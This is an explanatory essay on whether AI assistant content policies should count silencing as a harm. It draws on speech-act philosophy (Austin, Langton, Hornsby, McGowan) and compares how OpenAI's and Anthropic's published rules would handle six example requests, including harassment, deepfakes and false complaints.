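# Should AI content policies weigh outputs that silence or drive out other speakers?

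## What does it mean for one person's speech to silence another's?

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer requests or carry out tasks for users. The company that runs an assistant writes a content policy for it, a set of rules on what the assistant may produce and what users may do with it. Most limits in these policies are based on direct harm, meaning injury to identifiable people that an output causes or helps to cause, such as violence, fraud or severe distress.

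Legal scholars and philosophers have argued since the 1980s about how speech can leave other people less able to speak. Those who hold the silencing view think this loss is itself a reason to limit some speech, while those who hold the liberal view think it does not justify limits outside narrow categories such as threats and fraud. Most of that argument was about what governments may forbid. Companies now face a version of it because users can ask an AI assistant for material they hope will silence someone else.

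A company that asks only whether an output injures someone may allow outputs that silence people without injuring them. Suppose an angry resident spends a month sending hostile messages to the reporter who covers the council for a small-town paper. If she loses sleep and dreads opening her email, this is a familiar kind of harassment, and it counts as direct harm because of the distress it causes. But suppose the messages merely bore her. Clearing them still takes an hour each morning, and the paper pays her by the article. After a month she asks to cover sport instead, and the town loses its council reporter even though nobody has suffered severe distress.

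The lost reporting is a separate loss even where the distress is real, since she might recover completely and still never go back to the council. For this reason, Howard and Simpson (2026), in *Free Speech*, distinguish two arguments for restricting speech. One is that speech can damage other things we value, such as security or equal dignity, and the other is that it can damage speech itself. They quote the philosopher Ishani Maitra, who says a silenced speaker loses "benefits that speech, and only speech, can provide".

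Her readers lose something too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* treats the interests of speakers and listeners separately, and illustrates the second with a ban on Marx's *Capital*. Marx is dead and probably can't be wronged, so the living adults who wanted to read the book have the strongest complaint. The philosopher Joseph Raz goes further. He thinks that if we had to choose between giving our own view on a question and hearing everyone else's, we would choose to hear. No reader in the reporter's town was insulted, and most will never find out what they would have read, so a company would have trouble identifying victims among them. It could broaden its definition of "harm" to include unwritten articles, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give an unwritten article.

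Silencing, in the broad sense, is any way in which speech prevents others from speaking, being heard or doing what they mean to do with their words. Silencing in this sense isn't necessarily wrong. A chairman who orders a heckler to be quiet silences the heckler, and most of the audience may welcome it. Some philosophers use a narrower definition that includes only wrongful silencing. Caponetto (2016), in *Silencing Speech with Pornography*, counts a hearer's failure to recognise what a speaker is doing as silencing only when it is systematic and unjust, meaning that it comes from widespread beliefs about a group and affects the speaker just because she belongs to that group. A one-off misunderstanding between strangers would not qualify. The broad sense is more useful for a question about policy because it leaves open whether a given silence is wrong and what anyone should do about it.

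### Saying, doing and bringing about

People can also speak and still be silenced. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three things that a speaker does at once, which helps explain how this happens. Harris and McKinney, in *Speech-Act Theory*, explain the distinction with the sentence "You can't park your car there." Suppose a woman calls this out to a driver who has stopped beside a fire hydrant.

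Her locutionary act is uttering a sentence with that meaning. Her illocutionary act is what she does in saying it. The words alone don't settle which act that is, because she could use the same sentence to describe the local rules, order him off or make a joke. Suppose she means to warn him about a fine. Her perlocutionary act is what she brings about by saying it, which might be annoying him or getting him to move the car.

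Each of these can fail separately. If the driver has shouted at her before, she may say nothing. If she calls out and he takes her for a neighbour who is joking, she has said the words but he has received no warning. If he understands and parks there anyway, she has warned him but has not stopped him. Caponetto, following the philosopher Rae Langton, calls these failures locutionary silence, illocutionary disablement and perlocutionary frustration. Speakers often fail to get their way, so frustration on its own is a weak complaint.

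The driver who hears a joke has not given the woman what Austin called uptake, the hearer's recognition of the act the speaker means to perform. Austin held that you have warned an audience only if it hears you and takes your words in the right sense. In a plainer example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, I cannot bet you $100 on an election unless you accept. An attempt that fails in this way is a misfire.

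Harris and McKinney describe a rival school that denies warning works like betting and ties the act to the speaker's intention instead. On this view, the woman did warn the driver but failed to communicate with him. Maitra answers that a systematic inability to communicate still counts as silencing, since much of the value of being able to protest or refuse lies in other people understanding that you have. The dispute probably matters less to a company deciding what its assistant may write than to philosophers of language, because on either view the driver does not know that he has been warned.

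### Five routes to silence

Langton (2026), in *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech*, distinguishes two kinds of silence. In one, someone bans or punishes the speech, and in the other, the speech misfires. One of Langton's examples of a misfire is a black South African who tried to vote under apartheid. The vote did not count, which is different from being ordered not to vote. The distinction is a good start, but it was designed for laws and social norms, and some silencing online fits neither kind. Most cases of silencing happen in one of five ways.

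The most familiar form is deterrence, in which people stop speaking because it brings them harm or trouble. A teacher writes to the paper about a school closure, gets a week of abusive phone calls, and does not write again. The legal scholar Mari Matsuda observed in 1989, in a line that Howard and Simpson quote, that targets of racist speech "curtail their own exercise of speech rights". People may be deterred by fear for their safety, or equally by the time or tedium involved, as with the reporter who moved to sport. Laws deter in the same way, and lawyers speak of a chilling effect when a ban on one kind of speech frightens people away from similar speech that is lawful. Deterrence is hard to measure because unwritten letters leave no record and people also stop writing for other reasons.

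Drowning out happens when someone produces so much other material that a speaker cannot be found or heard, and it doesn't require hostility. Heckling is the old form. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whom Langton discusses at length, pointed out that rules of debate forbid heckling and so restrict one liberty of speech for the sake of another that matters more. For an example of the newer form, suppose a resident posts photographs of sewage in the river under the town's hashtag, and by evening the hashtag holds 4,000 cheerful posts about the summer fair. Anyone reading one of those posts would find nothing wrong with it. On Austin's account, the resident has not warned the town, because an audience has to hear a warning for it to count as one.

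Speech can also discredit a speaker, so that people hear and understand her but no longer believe her or take her seriously. A nurse who trained abroad reports a run of medication errors, but her managers have read for years that such nurses exaggerate, and they file the report away. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads people to give a speaker less credence than she deserves. People who lose credibility because they were caught lying have not been wronged, since they deserve less credence.

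In illocutionary disablement, a speaker's words fail to count as the act the speaker intended. This is easy to confuse with discrediting, but the nurse's managers know that she is reporting an error and just don't believe her. Suppose pranksters set up a dozen joke accounts in the name of the town's flood warden. When the real warden posts that the river will rise tonight, people laugh and pass it on, and nobody takes it as a warning. Caponetto repeats an example from the philosopher Rebecca Kukla, in which a woman runs a workplace and her male staff hear her orders as requests. People can also disable their own speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the habitual promise-breaker, who in time can no longer make a promise because nobody around him will accept one. Langton's best-known argument is about disablement caused by other people's speech. She argues that pornography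 can stop a woman's refusal from counting as a refusal.

The last route is removal through false complaints. A restaurant owner who dislikes a critic persuades 30 friends to report the critic's account for selling counterfeit goods, and the platform closes it. The friends make their false claims to the platform, not to the critic or the critic's readers, and the platform does the silencing, possibly in good faith. In Austin's terms, the critic cannot perform even the locutionary act, at least on the platform where the readers are.

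The routes also overlap. Langton notes that people who know their words will not count may not bother to say them. Harris and McKinney report a stronger argument from the philosopher Elmar Unnsteinsson. He argues that nobody can rationally intend what she believes to be impossible, so a speaker who is sure she will be misunderstood cannot rationally try to communicate. From the outside, this kind of disablement looks just like deterrence, because in both cases someone who used to speak has stopped.

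### Six requests

An assistant might receive any of the following requests.

1. Write 200 differently worded insults to a named local reporter, "so she stops writing about us".
2. Write one harsh, accurate critique of an article by the same reporter.
3. Make a sexual image of a named councillor.
4. Make a satirical video of a prime minister, with a label saying that it is satire.
5. Write a batch of false complaints to get an activist's account removed.
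6. Write an essay arguing that members of a certain religious group should not be believed on public matters.

The user says the insults are meant to deter the reporter. They might also drown out her real readers if the user posts them under her articles instead of sending them to her inbox. Varied wording makes both effects stronger. A filter can catch 200 copies of one insult, and they look like the work of a single crank, whereas 200 different insults look like the work of a town that has turned against her. The critique could deter her too, since some writers would find one page of accurate criticism harder to bear than any number of stupid insults. It could also discredit her, though if it is accurate, she may not have earned some of the credibility she loses.

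Both requests about politicians ask for a deepfake, a synthetic image, audio or video that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. The councillor might stop attending public meetings once the image circulates (deterrence), or find that colleagues who have seen it no longer take her seriously (discrediting). If Langton is right about pornography, disablement is possible too. For the prime minister, the most likely route is discrediting through ridicule. Viewers can see from the label that the words are not the prime minister's, but the label can be lost when people crop and repost the video. Over time, viewers who have seen many such videos might also mistake a genuine announcement for another joke. That would be disablement, though no single video would have caused it.

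The false complaints are meant to silence the activist by removal, because the user wants the account taken down. They may also deter other activists, who may decide to post less after seeing the account disappear.

The essay doesn't name or threaten anyone. If it silences members of the group, it does so by discrediting them, because readers it persuades will discount what members say before hearing it. Members who expect that reception may stop speaking in public. Matsuda described the two effects together, people withdrawing from discussion and people losing credibility within it. The essay is also an opinion on a public question, addressed to readers who can reject it, and defenders of the liberal view are most concerned to protect that kind of speech.

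## What do AI companies' rules forbid now, and for what reasons?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, forbid most of the six requests. Most of their rules against these requests exist to prevent direct harm, but a few protect voting, public debate or freedom from censorship even when nobody gets hurt. The rules leave gaps when a user tries to silence someone without threats, lies or bigotry.

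### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI has two sets of rules. The Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and the usage policies tell customers what they may do with them. In the October 2025 edition of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) set itself three goals: to put useful models in people's hands, to prevent serious harm to users or others, and to protect its own "license to operate" from legal and reputational damage. Protecting a reputation is already a reason other than direct harm, since a company might have its assistant decline a request that would injure nobody to avoid bad press.

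OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. One is minimising harm, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as respecting firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable consequences of what a model does. Two others are human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care for the people a model's work affects. If a reporter gives up covering the council after 200 insults, that is a foreseeable consequence, and it reduces her agency. But values this broad also cover the councillor whose career her articles might end, so they don't settle much without more specific rules.

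Each specific rule has a level of authority, which determines who can override it. Nobody, including OpenAI, can override a root rule in a conversation. OpenAI can adjust a system rule for a particular product or age group. The next levels down are developer rules, which businesses that build on OpenAI's models can change, and user rules, which the user can lift by saying so explicitly. Context alone can override the weakest rules, called guidelines. In OpenAI's example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

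OpenAI tries to keep its list of unbreakable "root" rules short. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it says it expects AI to become something like basic internet infrastructure, so it limits intellectual freedom only where it thinks it has to. In 2025 it described root rules as mostly bans on behaviour that could contribute to catastrophes, physically injure people, break the law or undermine the levels of authority. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 edition with its predecessor and found those levels essentially unchanged. OpenAI's explanation of what root rules are for now puts a little less weight on physical harm and a little more on exposing private information and breaking the law.

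The level of a rule makes a large difference for insults. A root rule forbids the model to write slurs, insults or demeaning language about people because of protected traits such as race, religion, gender or disability, although it may quote such language to analyse or criticise it. Abuse of an individual falls under a user rule, under which the model should avoid gratuitous abuse and harassment "unless explicitly instructed to do so". That exception applies only if the context breaks no other rule.

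In two of OpenAI's own examples, the model's response depends on which trait the user wants to exclude. One user wants an advertisement for a flatmate in Brooklyn that excludes white people, and the model should leave out the exclusion because it is discriminatory. Another user wants the advertisement to exclude parents, and the model should write it. Both advertisements turn some people away, so the harm to those people can't explain the difference. OpenAI seems to be applying a principle of equal treatment, which is related to preventing harm but separate from it.

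The examples for the abuse rule are much milder than anything the reporter would receive. In one, a short, balding computer science professor asks the model to make fun of him, and it should comply. OpenAI's March 2026 explanation again used a request to be roasted as its example of how a user can override the rule. Somebody who asks for jokes about himself has consented to them, but the rule doesn't mention consent, so as written, a user could also override it to get insults about somebody else.

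That wording comes from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to the rules on hate or abuse in the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions, which dealt largely with teenagers and accuracy. The October 2026 revision adjusted some defaults, and the abuse rule is a default. Mowshowitz confirms that users can still explicitly override defaults.

The usage policies are stricter about harassment than the Spec. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) forbid customers to use its services for "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation", with no exception for explicit instructions. The stated reason, that "Everyone has a right to safety and security", concerns direct harm. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) replaced that edition on 20 November and again put safety first among the company's reasons. Businesses that pass on direct access to the models now need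 OpenAI's approval, a change that EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reported beforehand.

Because there are two sets of rules, a model that followed the Spec literally could write the insults, and OpenAI could then suspend the user who asked for them. The reporter might have received all 200 before the suspension.

### Where OpenAI goes beyond injury

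OpenAI has a root rule against material designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. The model should decline to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, but it should write a persuasive speech for a candidate if the audience is the general public. The rule applies even if the neighbour doesn't suffer and is happy with his new opinion. OpenAI's stated reason is "safeguarding the integrity of civic conversations".

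The rule protects people as listeners and voters more than as speakers. Suppose the neighbour speaks at every council meeting, and the user wants a letter that plays on his insecurities so that he stays at home. The letter would stop him from voicing his opinion of the mayor without changing that opinion, so a rule about changing political views doesn't clearly cover it. A sensible model would probably still refuse to write it.

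OpenAI comes closest to the silencing view in its red-line principles, a short list of commitments that apply to every use of its models. It promises not to allow the models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion" or for "eroding participation in civic processes". Mowshowitz reports that the red lines didn't change in October 2026. A town could lose much of its civic participation without anyone suffering severe distress, so the commitment on civic participation can't rest on direct harm alone.

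The commitment's reach is unclear because OpenAI does not define exclusion or a civic process. An election is obviously a civic process and a council meeting probably is, but a newspaper's coverage of the meeting may not be. OpenAI also put the red lines in the Spec's overview, which it wrote mainly for human readers, and the direct instructions to the model come later. The reporter's protection would therefore depend on how broadly OpenAI or its model applies a general promise.

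OpenAI mostly seems to mean the user's freedom when it talks about freedom of expression. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* endorses "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should help people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. This is close to the liberal view. In the reporter's case, it counts in favour of the resident who wants the insults, because he is the one using the assistant. A policy could also give weight to the reporter's freedom to write, but a commitment to users doesn't do that by itself.

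### Anthropic's list of forbidden uses

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, lists what customers may not do with its products. Anthropic says the policy is meant to stop people using them to "create or contribute to real-world harm". The company can warn, limit or ban customers who break the rules, and its automatic safeguards block some outputs as the model produces them.

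Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers harassment under a heading about cruel, abusive or psychologically harmful conduct. Customers may not shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully or harass individuals, or coordinate the harassment or intimidation of a person or group. This protection doesn't depend on the target's race or religion, so it covers a reporter as much as anyone else. Judging by the heading, these clauses are about direct harm.

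The same is mostly true of the clause on doxxing, which means exposing who or where somebody is so that others can go after them. Anthropic forbids customers to unmask anonymous people or compile dossiers on them in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. An anonymous blogger may well stop writing once the neighbours know who it is. Anthropic doesn't list silencing someone among the forbidden purposes, though in practice many people who unmask a blogger will also have one of the listed purposes. OpenAI covers doxxing under a root rule on privacy, which lets a model give out a mayor's office telephone number but not her personal one.

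Several other clauses apply even when there is no victim. Customers may not create fake personas or accounts to mislead people about where a message comes from or "how widely a view is held". They may not publish through a network of outlets that only look independent, or plant material whose origin is disguised where search engines and AI systems will pick it up. Any of these could drown out a genuine speaker or make her look isolated. Anthropic groups them under deceptive campaigns and artificial activity, so it appears to object to the dishonesty, but the clauses still give some protection to speakers who have to compete with fake ones.

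Anthropic also forbids content or behaviour designed to "discourage legitimate political participation through deception or intimidation". Unlike the rules on fake accounts, this one is meant to prevent people's withdrawal from public life, but it applies only if the customer uses deception or intimidation to make them withdraw. A customer would break the rule by frightening a resident away from a public meeting, but not by persuading her with honest arguments that the meeting is a waste of time.

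The clause that protects speech most directly bans customers from using Claude to find specific content for a government organisation to censor. The ban applies even if nobody is hurt, for example when a government quietly removes posts whose authors never notice. It doesn't cover a property developer who owns the residents' online forum and wants a list of posts criticising the development so that he can delete them. Anthropic says this part of the policy doesn't prohibit content moderation, and the developer could describe his deletions as moderation. Anthropic can also agree a different version of the ban with certain government customers if it thinks the safeguards are adequate.

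Whether these clauses rest on harm depends on how broadly one defines harm. Anthropic doesn't define "real-world harm" in the policy. If it includes damage to elections and public debate, every rule on the list prevents harm, but so would a rule against silencing. If it means only injury to identifiable people, the rules on fake crowds, political participation and censorship must have some other basis. The narrower meaning is more useful here because, under the broader one, both sides of the argument about silencing could say they only want to prevent harm.

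Besides the Usage Policy, Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, which describes what the company wants the model to be like. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's preference for rules of action. Claude may therefore refuse requests that the Usage Policy doesn't cover.

### The six requests under these rules

The table gives the likely result for each request under the rules' published wording, but the assistants may act differently in practice. OpenAI acknowledged in the Spec that its models didn't yet fully follow it, and Anthropic says that triggering one of its automatic blocks doesn't by itself mean a user has broken a rule.

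| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 insults for a reporter | Usage policies forbid it, but the Spec leaves room for it | Forbids it | Safety and psychological harm |
| One harsh, accurate critique | Allows it | Allows it | No rule against it |
| Sexual image of a councillor | Forbids it | Forbids it | Safety and psychological harm |
| Labelled satirical video | Probably allows it | Allows it | Viewers know it is satire |
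| False complaints about an activist | Probably forbids it | Forbids it | Deception |
| Essay against believing a religious group | Probably forbids it | Probably forbids it | Equal treatment |

The insults are the hardest case for OpenAI's rules because the user is attacking the reporter for her work. If he asked for sexist insults, the root rule on hateful content would apply, and he couldn't lift it. But if he asks for 200 insults about her prose style and her haircut, only the user rule on abuse clearly applies, and an explicit instruction like his can lift that rule. The model might still refuse under the red lines, or because the messages would be illegal harassment where the user lives. Anthropic's policy is simpler to apply because it forbids harassing any individual. If the user also posts the insults under a dozen invented names, he breaks its rule on fake personas as well.

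The resident might try to get round the rules by writing one insult himself and asking for 199 paraphrases. OpenAI has a root rule that the model should comply with limited requests to transform text the user has supplied, even where it would otherwise refuse to produce such text. Translation, summary and paraphrase all count. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has the material gains little from another version of it, and could often get one from simpler tools. This makes sense for a woman who wants to translate an abusive email to show the police, but less sense for the resident, who has one insult and needs 200 that look different. The word "limited" might rule out such a large batch, but OpenAI's reason for the exception concerns access to the content, not the number of versions a user wants.

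The accurate critique is easier to judge. Ordinary criticism of published work isn't harassment, though someone reading Anthropic's policy very literally could argue that a list of a reporter's mistakes shames her. OpenAI's rule is about gratuitous abuse, and an accurate point about an article isn't gratuitous. Both companies' rules would still allow the critique even if the reporter found it so painful that she stopped writing.

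OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules forbid the sexual image whether or not the councillor stays in politics. OpenAI forbids non-consensual intimate content for safety reasons, and its Spec described sexual deepfakes as a "hard line" even while the company was considering allowing erotica for adults. Anthropic forbids customers to create such images, threaten to share them, or build tools for making them. A rule based on silencing would add another reason for the ban without changing the result.

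Whether the rules allow the satirical video depends heavily on its label. Anthropic makes an exception to its ban on impersonation for "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction", and separately forbids synthetic media that falsely appear to come from a real candidate or official. OpenAI's rule on political manipulation lets the model produce political content about a named politician for a broad audience. A user who labels the video has done what Anthropic requires. If a stranger later crops out the label, the stranger is responsible for misleading viewers.

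Anthropic's ban on deceptive information about a person would cover the false complaints, and OpenAI's ban on defamation would cover most invented accusations of wrongdoing. Both bans apply because the accusations are false, regardless of what happens to the activist's account. Suppose the user has instead found 40 old posts in which the activist did break a minor platform rule, such as failing to credit a photograph. He asks for a truthful complaint about each, hoping that together they will get the account closed. Anthropic might regard 40 complaints as harassment, but its ban on deceptive information would not apply.

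The essay about the religious group probably falls under both companies' rules on protected traits. Telling readers to disbelieve people because of their religion is demeaning and encourages discrimination. The classification is arguable, since OpenAI wants its model to discuss concerns about religion's role in public life. A user who asked for an essay on whether clergy should have special influence over school policy would probably get one.

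The protection is weaker if the user changes the target. An essay arguing that nobody should believe local reporters, or members of a tenants' union, could discredit its targets in the same way as the original essay. Neither company lists occupation or union membership as a protected trait, although both lists are open-ended. There may be good reasons to treat the cases differently, since religious groups have a long history of persecution and people need to be free to criticise the press. But those reasons concern equality and the value of criticism, and the amount of silencing could be similar.

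### Silencing by permitted means

In most of the gaps, the user wants to silence someone and has found a permitted way to do it. For example, the reporter discussed earlier was bored by hostile messages but not distressed. An opponent could instead ask an assistant for 200 polite, slightly different requests for clarification of her last article, so that answering them takes up her week. The requests aren't abusive, and they don't deceive or intimidate her, so Anthropic's rule on political participation wouldn't apply even if reporting counted as participation. Anthropic's ban on spam is perhaps the best available objection, but "spam" is a strange name for 200 questions that are each reasonable.

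The hashtag that filled up with cheerful posts about the summer fair is another example. If the posts come from invented residents, Anthropic's rules on deceptive campaigns forbid them. If the town's tourist office publishes all 4,000 under its own name, nobody is pretending to be anyone else, though the posts still push the resident's photographs of sewage out of view. According to the 2025 Spec, OpenAI's usage policies forbid political messaging at scale, but posts about a summer fair aren't political.

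Companies have a practical reason to write rules about methods. In explaining the Spec, OpenAI points out that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation, what the user intends or what will happen to the output. It can recognise a slur or a fake testimonial from the text alone, but it usually can't tell whether 40 truthful complaints come from a conscientious neighbour or from someone with a grudge.

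Sometimes the user states the purpose outright. The resident says he wants the insults "so she stops writing about us", and the person drafting the complaints says they are meant to get the account removed. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says its models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. A model with good judgement would notice such a purpose, but the published rules give it little help in deciding whether wanting someone to stop talking is a reason to refuse when the method is otherwise acceptable.

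## Can speech take away another person's power to speak?

Hardly anyone denies that abusive messages can frighten people into silence, or that a flood of posts can bury what they write. Some philosophers go further and claim that speech can take away a woman's power to do things by speaking, even if it leaves her free to say whatever she likes. If they are right, an AI assistant could help to silence people in this sense even if they keep talking.

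The claim that speech can silence other people began as an argument about pornography. In 1987 the American legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon wrote that "the free speech of men silences the free speech of women". Maitra (2009), in *Silencing Speech*, explains why many people dismissed this as confused. MacKinnon seems plainly wrong if she meant that pornography stops women from uttering words, and it is hard to see what else the silencing could consist in.

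The philosophers Rae Langton and Jennifer Hornsby answered this question using Austin's account of speech acts. Langton set out the idea in *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts* (1993), and Hornsby developed her own version in *Disempowered Speech* (1995). They replied to critics together in *Free Speech and Illocution* (1998). Their argument has five steps.

1. Freedom of speech protects people's power to do things with words, such as warning and refusing, as well as their power to utter them.
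2. A speaker can do some of these things only if she gets uptake, which means that the hearer recognises what she is trying to do.
3. Some speech changes what hearers recognise.
4. So some speech can stop other people from doing things with their words.
5. So some speech can curtail other people's freedom of speech.

The last two steps follow from the first three, so critics have to attack one of those. Hornsby and Langton defend step 1 by arguing that "speech" in this debate should mean whatever the justification for free speech gives us reason to protect. People want free speech so that they can protest, inform and argue, and just making the sounds would be worth very little to them. *How to Screw Things with Words* (Finlayson 2014) repeats a thought experiment from the philosopher Caroline West, in which a government puts a chip in every citizen's brain that switches off their understanding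 of English whenever a member of a certain group speaks. Members of the group can say anything they like without punishment, but it would be odd to call their speech free. Step 1 doesn't protect every act, though, since nobody thinks free speech includes the power to knight people or name ships.

Step 3 can happen in ordinary ways. The pranksters who set up joke accounts in the flood warden's name needed no chips to change what readers recognised. Langton and Hornsby claim that something similar can happen to a whole group of speakers because of what other people believe about that group.

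### A refusal that the hearer misses

Their main example is a woman who says "no" to a man who wants sex, and means it. He has watched a lot of pornography in which women say "no" without meaning it, and he takes her "no" as part of the game and rapes her. On this account, she has not managed to refuse, although she used the ordinary word for it, because he doesn't recognise that she is trying to.

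Langton compares the woman to an actor in an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson. While on stage, the actor sees a real fire at the back of the theatre and shouts "Fire!", but the audience thinks he is still performing. He can add that he means it, but a character in the play might say that too. The woman has the same trouble if the man has seen women act out every form of protest while supposedly enjoying themselves.

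A man might also understand that a woman is refusing and rape her anyway. McGowan (2009), in *On Silencing and Sexual Refusal*, points out that this woman has not been silenced in Langton and Hornsby's sense, because she did communicate her refusal. Langton calls this perlocutionary frustration, and it is no less terrible. The silencing argument describes a further harm that a woman may suffer, the loss of her ability to communicate refusal, and was never meant to explain what is wrong with rape in general.

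McGowan also explains how pornography is supposed to cause the loss. It shows women who say "no" and do not intend to refuse. Some viewers come to believe that real women do the same, and some of those viewers then fail to recognise a real refusal. Each step is an empirical claim that could be true of some viewers and false of others.

### Causing silence and setting the rules

Hornsby claimed only that pornography causes silence in this way. MacKinnon and Langton originally went further and said that pornography itself silences women, by fixing what their words count as. If a spectator at a tennis match shouts "Fault!" and the player believes him and stops playing, the spectator has influenced the game. But when the umpire calls "Fault!", the call makes the serve a fault for the purposes of the match. According to an MIT lecture handout on her argument, Langton classes pornography with calls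 like the umpire's, and with orders and authorisations.

MacKinnon's own comparison is a "Whites Only" sign. A café owner who hangs one on her door discriminates by hanging it, and it would be perverse to say that she only causes discrimination later. But she can do this with a sign because she owns the café. If a teenager hangs the same sign on the café door as a cruel prank, it may frighten customers away, but it doesn't change whom the café will serve.

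Critics object that pornographers are more like the spectator or the teenager, because nobody appointed them to decide what a woman's "no" means and many viewers know they are watching a fantasy. The MIT handout treats pornography's authority as a crucial issue for Langton. Her defenders can reply that authority doesn't always come from an official position. A fashion magazine can set the standard for what counts as stylish among its readers just because they treat it as the judge. Pornography might have this kind of authority among 15-year-old boys but not among their mothers.

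This reply gives pornographers some authority over their viewers, but the woman who says "no" may never have been one of those viewers. Friends playing cricket in their own garden can agree that a ball over the hedge counts as six runs, but their agreement doesn't change the scoring in somebody else's match. Similarly, a group of men may share a rule about what "no" means, and the rule will explain how they behave, but it's much less clear that it can determine what a woman outside the group has done by saying "no".

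But steps 1 to 5 don't depend on pornographers having any authority. The pranksters had no authority to decide what counts as a flood warning, and they still prevented one. The objection is probably serious for the claim that pornography sets the rules, but it doesn't affect the claim about causes.

### Langton's 2026 version

In her 2026 lecture, Langton rebuilt the argument on H. L. A. Hart's distinction between directive and empowering legal rules. Directive rules, such as a law against theft, impose duties, and someone who breaks one has done wrong and may be punished. Empowering rules enable people to do things they otherwise could not, such as marry or make a will. Someone who gets the formalities of a will wrong breaks no duty but fails to make a will. Hart called the failed document a "nullity", which is the legal equivalent of Austin's misfire.

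Hart thought the possibility of failure was part of the rule itself. If a player could score without getting the ball between the posts, there would be no scoring rule. Langton concludes from this that a rule which gives some people a power can withhold it from others. For a long time British law enabled a man and a woman to marry, which made a wedding between two men legally void. In a book published in 1736, after his death, the English judge Matthew Hale wrote that a wife could not retract the consent she had given by marrying. Under that principle, which survived until 1991, a wife could lawfully say "no" to her husband, but her "no" had no legal force. According to Langton, around a third of UN member states still seem to have comparable laws.

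These two kinds of rule match the two kinds of silence described earlier. Directive rules can ban speech, and empowering rules can make it misfire. In her view, free speech therefore needs both the absence of bans and rules that enable people to perform the speech acts that matter.

Langton thinks that social rules also both govern what people do and make some acts possible. One rule requires people to keep their promises, but nobody could make a promise without a practice that lets people bind themselves by saying "I promise". She suggests that refusing, protesting and telling each other things depend on similar practices. Pornography might then be "like the law" in that it might set rules for how men treat women and also help determine what counts as a woman's consent.

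Langton's evidence is a 2013 study of how young people in England understand consent, which Coy and colleagues wrote for the Office of the Children's Commissioner. Teenagers in the study described pornography as showing how people have sex and as setting a standard that real sex should meet. Langton interprets this as a directive rule, one that tells people what to do. The researchers also gave the teenagers invented stories in which nobody legally consented. Legal consent requires a person to agree by choice and to have the freedom and capacity to choose. The teenagers still tended to see consent. In one story, three boys rape a 14-year-old girl. Some of the teenagers blamed her top, and one compared it to a door marked "Fire Exit", which people will naturally go through if there is a fire. Langton infers that, under the rules of this subculture, a girl's clothes may count as her consent,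 making what she says irrelevant.

The remarks are disturbing, but they support the silencing argument less directly than they seem to. In Langton's description, the teenagers explained why the girl's clothes were saying yes although she had said no. They may have recognised her refusal and thought that the top outweighed it. One called the rape her fault for wearing it, and people can blame a girl this way while knowing that she refused. The teenagers were also judging a story about other people, which may differ from understanding someone who is talking to them. The study, as Langton uses it, also doesn't show that pornography gave them these ideas. People blamed rape on women's clothes long before teenagers could watch pornography on their phones.

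Langton acknowledges that her argument is missing a key piece, namely a description of the social rules that empower ordinary speech. Lawyers can list what a valid will needs, but nobody has written a similar list for a protest. She also leaves open who is responsible for creating such rules and which speech acts matter enough to need them. A company that wanted its assistant to avoid damaging these rules would first have to find out what they are.

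### Failed communication, doubted sincerity and smothered testimony

Other philosophers have described related losses, and some of their versions avoid problems in the original. Ishani Maitra asks whether the speaker has communicated, rather than whether an act has taken place. Suppose a patient tells her doctor, "I can't go on like this," meaning it as a request for stronger treatment. The doctor has picked up the idea that women her age complain for company, so he takes it as small talk and changes the subject. Philosophers could argue about whether she made a request, but she clearly failed to get it across. McGowan thinks this account suits Langton and Hornsby's purposes better than their own.

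McGowan adds a case in which communication succeeds. A man understands that a woman means to refuse him, but he believes she has no authority to do so, perhaps because she is his wife or because he has paid her. An employer might think the same about a worker who refuses overtime. McGowan argues that a refusal requires authority as well as communication. If Sally tells Carl that Cindy doesn't want to sleep with him, Carl may have excellent evidence of what Cindy wants, but Sally hasn't refused on her behalf, because only Cindy has authority over who may touch her. Maitra disagrees and thinks it is enough for the hearer to recognize that the speaker means to refuse. Caponetto takes a position between them in *The Pragmatic Structure of Refusal*, arguing that a speaker needs authority only when she is turning down a request for permission, and not when she is declining an invitation.

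McGowan doesn't think the man who denies a woman's authority raises a free speech issue, because he understood what she was telling him. McGowan still considers what he does a serious harm. So even a philosopher sympathetic to the silencing argument can hold that one kind of silencing falls outside freedom of speech.

In later work, McGowan describes cases in which the hearer recognises the act but doubts that the speaker means it. She calls this sincerity silencing. A dinner guest says no to a second helping, and her host, who thinks good manners require guests to say no at first, fills her plate. It matters much more when a man makes the same assumption about a woman who refuses sex. Schiller's *Illocutionary Harm* discusses a similar case from the philosopher Samia Hesni, in which a man recognises that a woman intends to refuse but decides that deep down she wants to have sex with him.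 Hesni uses the case to argue against Langton. The woman seems to suffer much the same harm whether he misses her intention or discounts it, so failed uptake may not be what matters. In both cases he treats her as though she had no standing to refuse.

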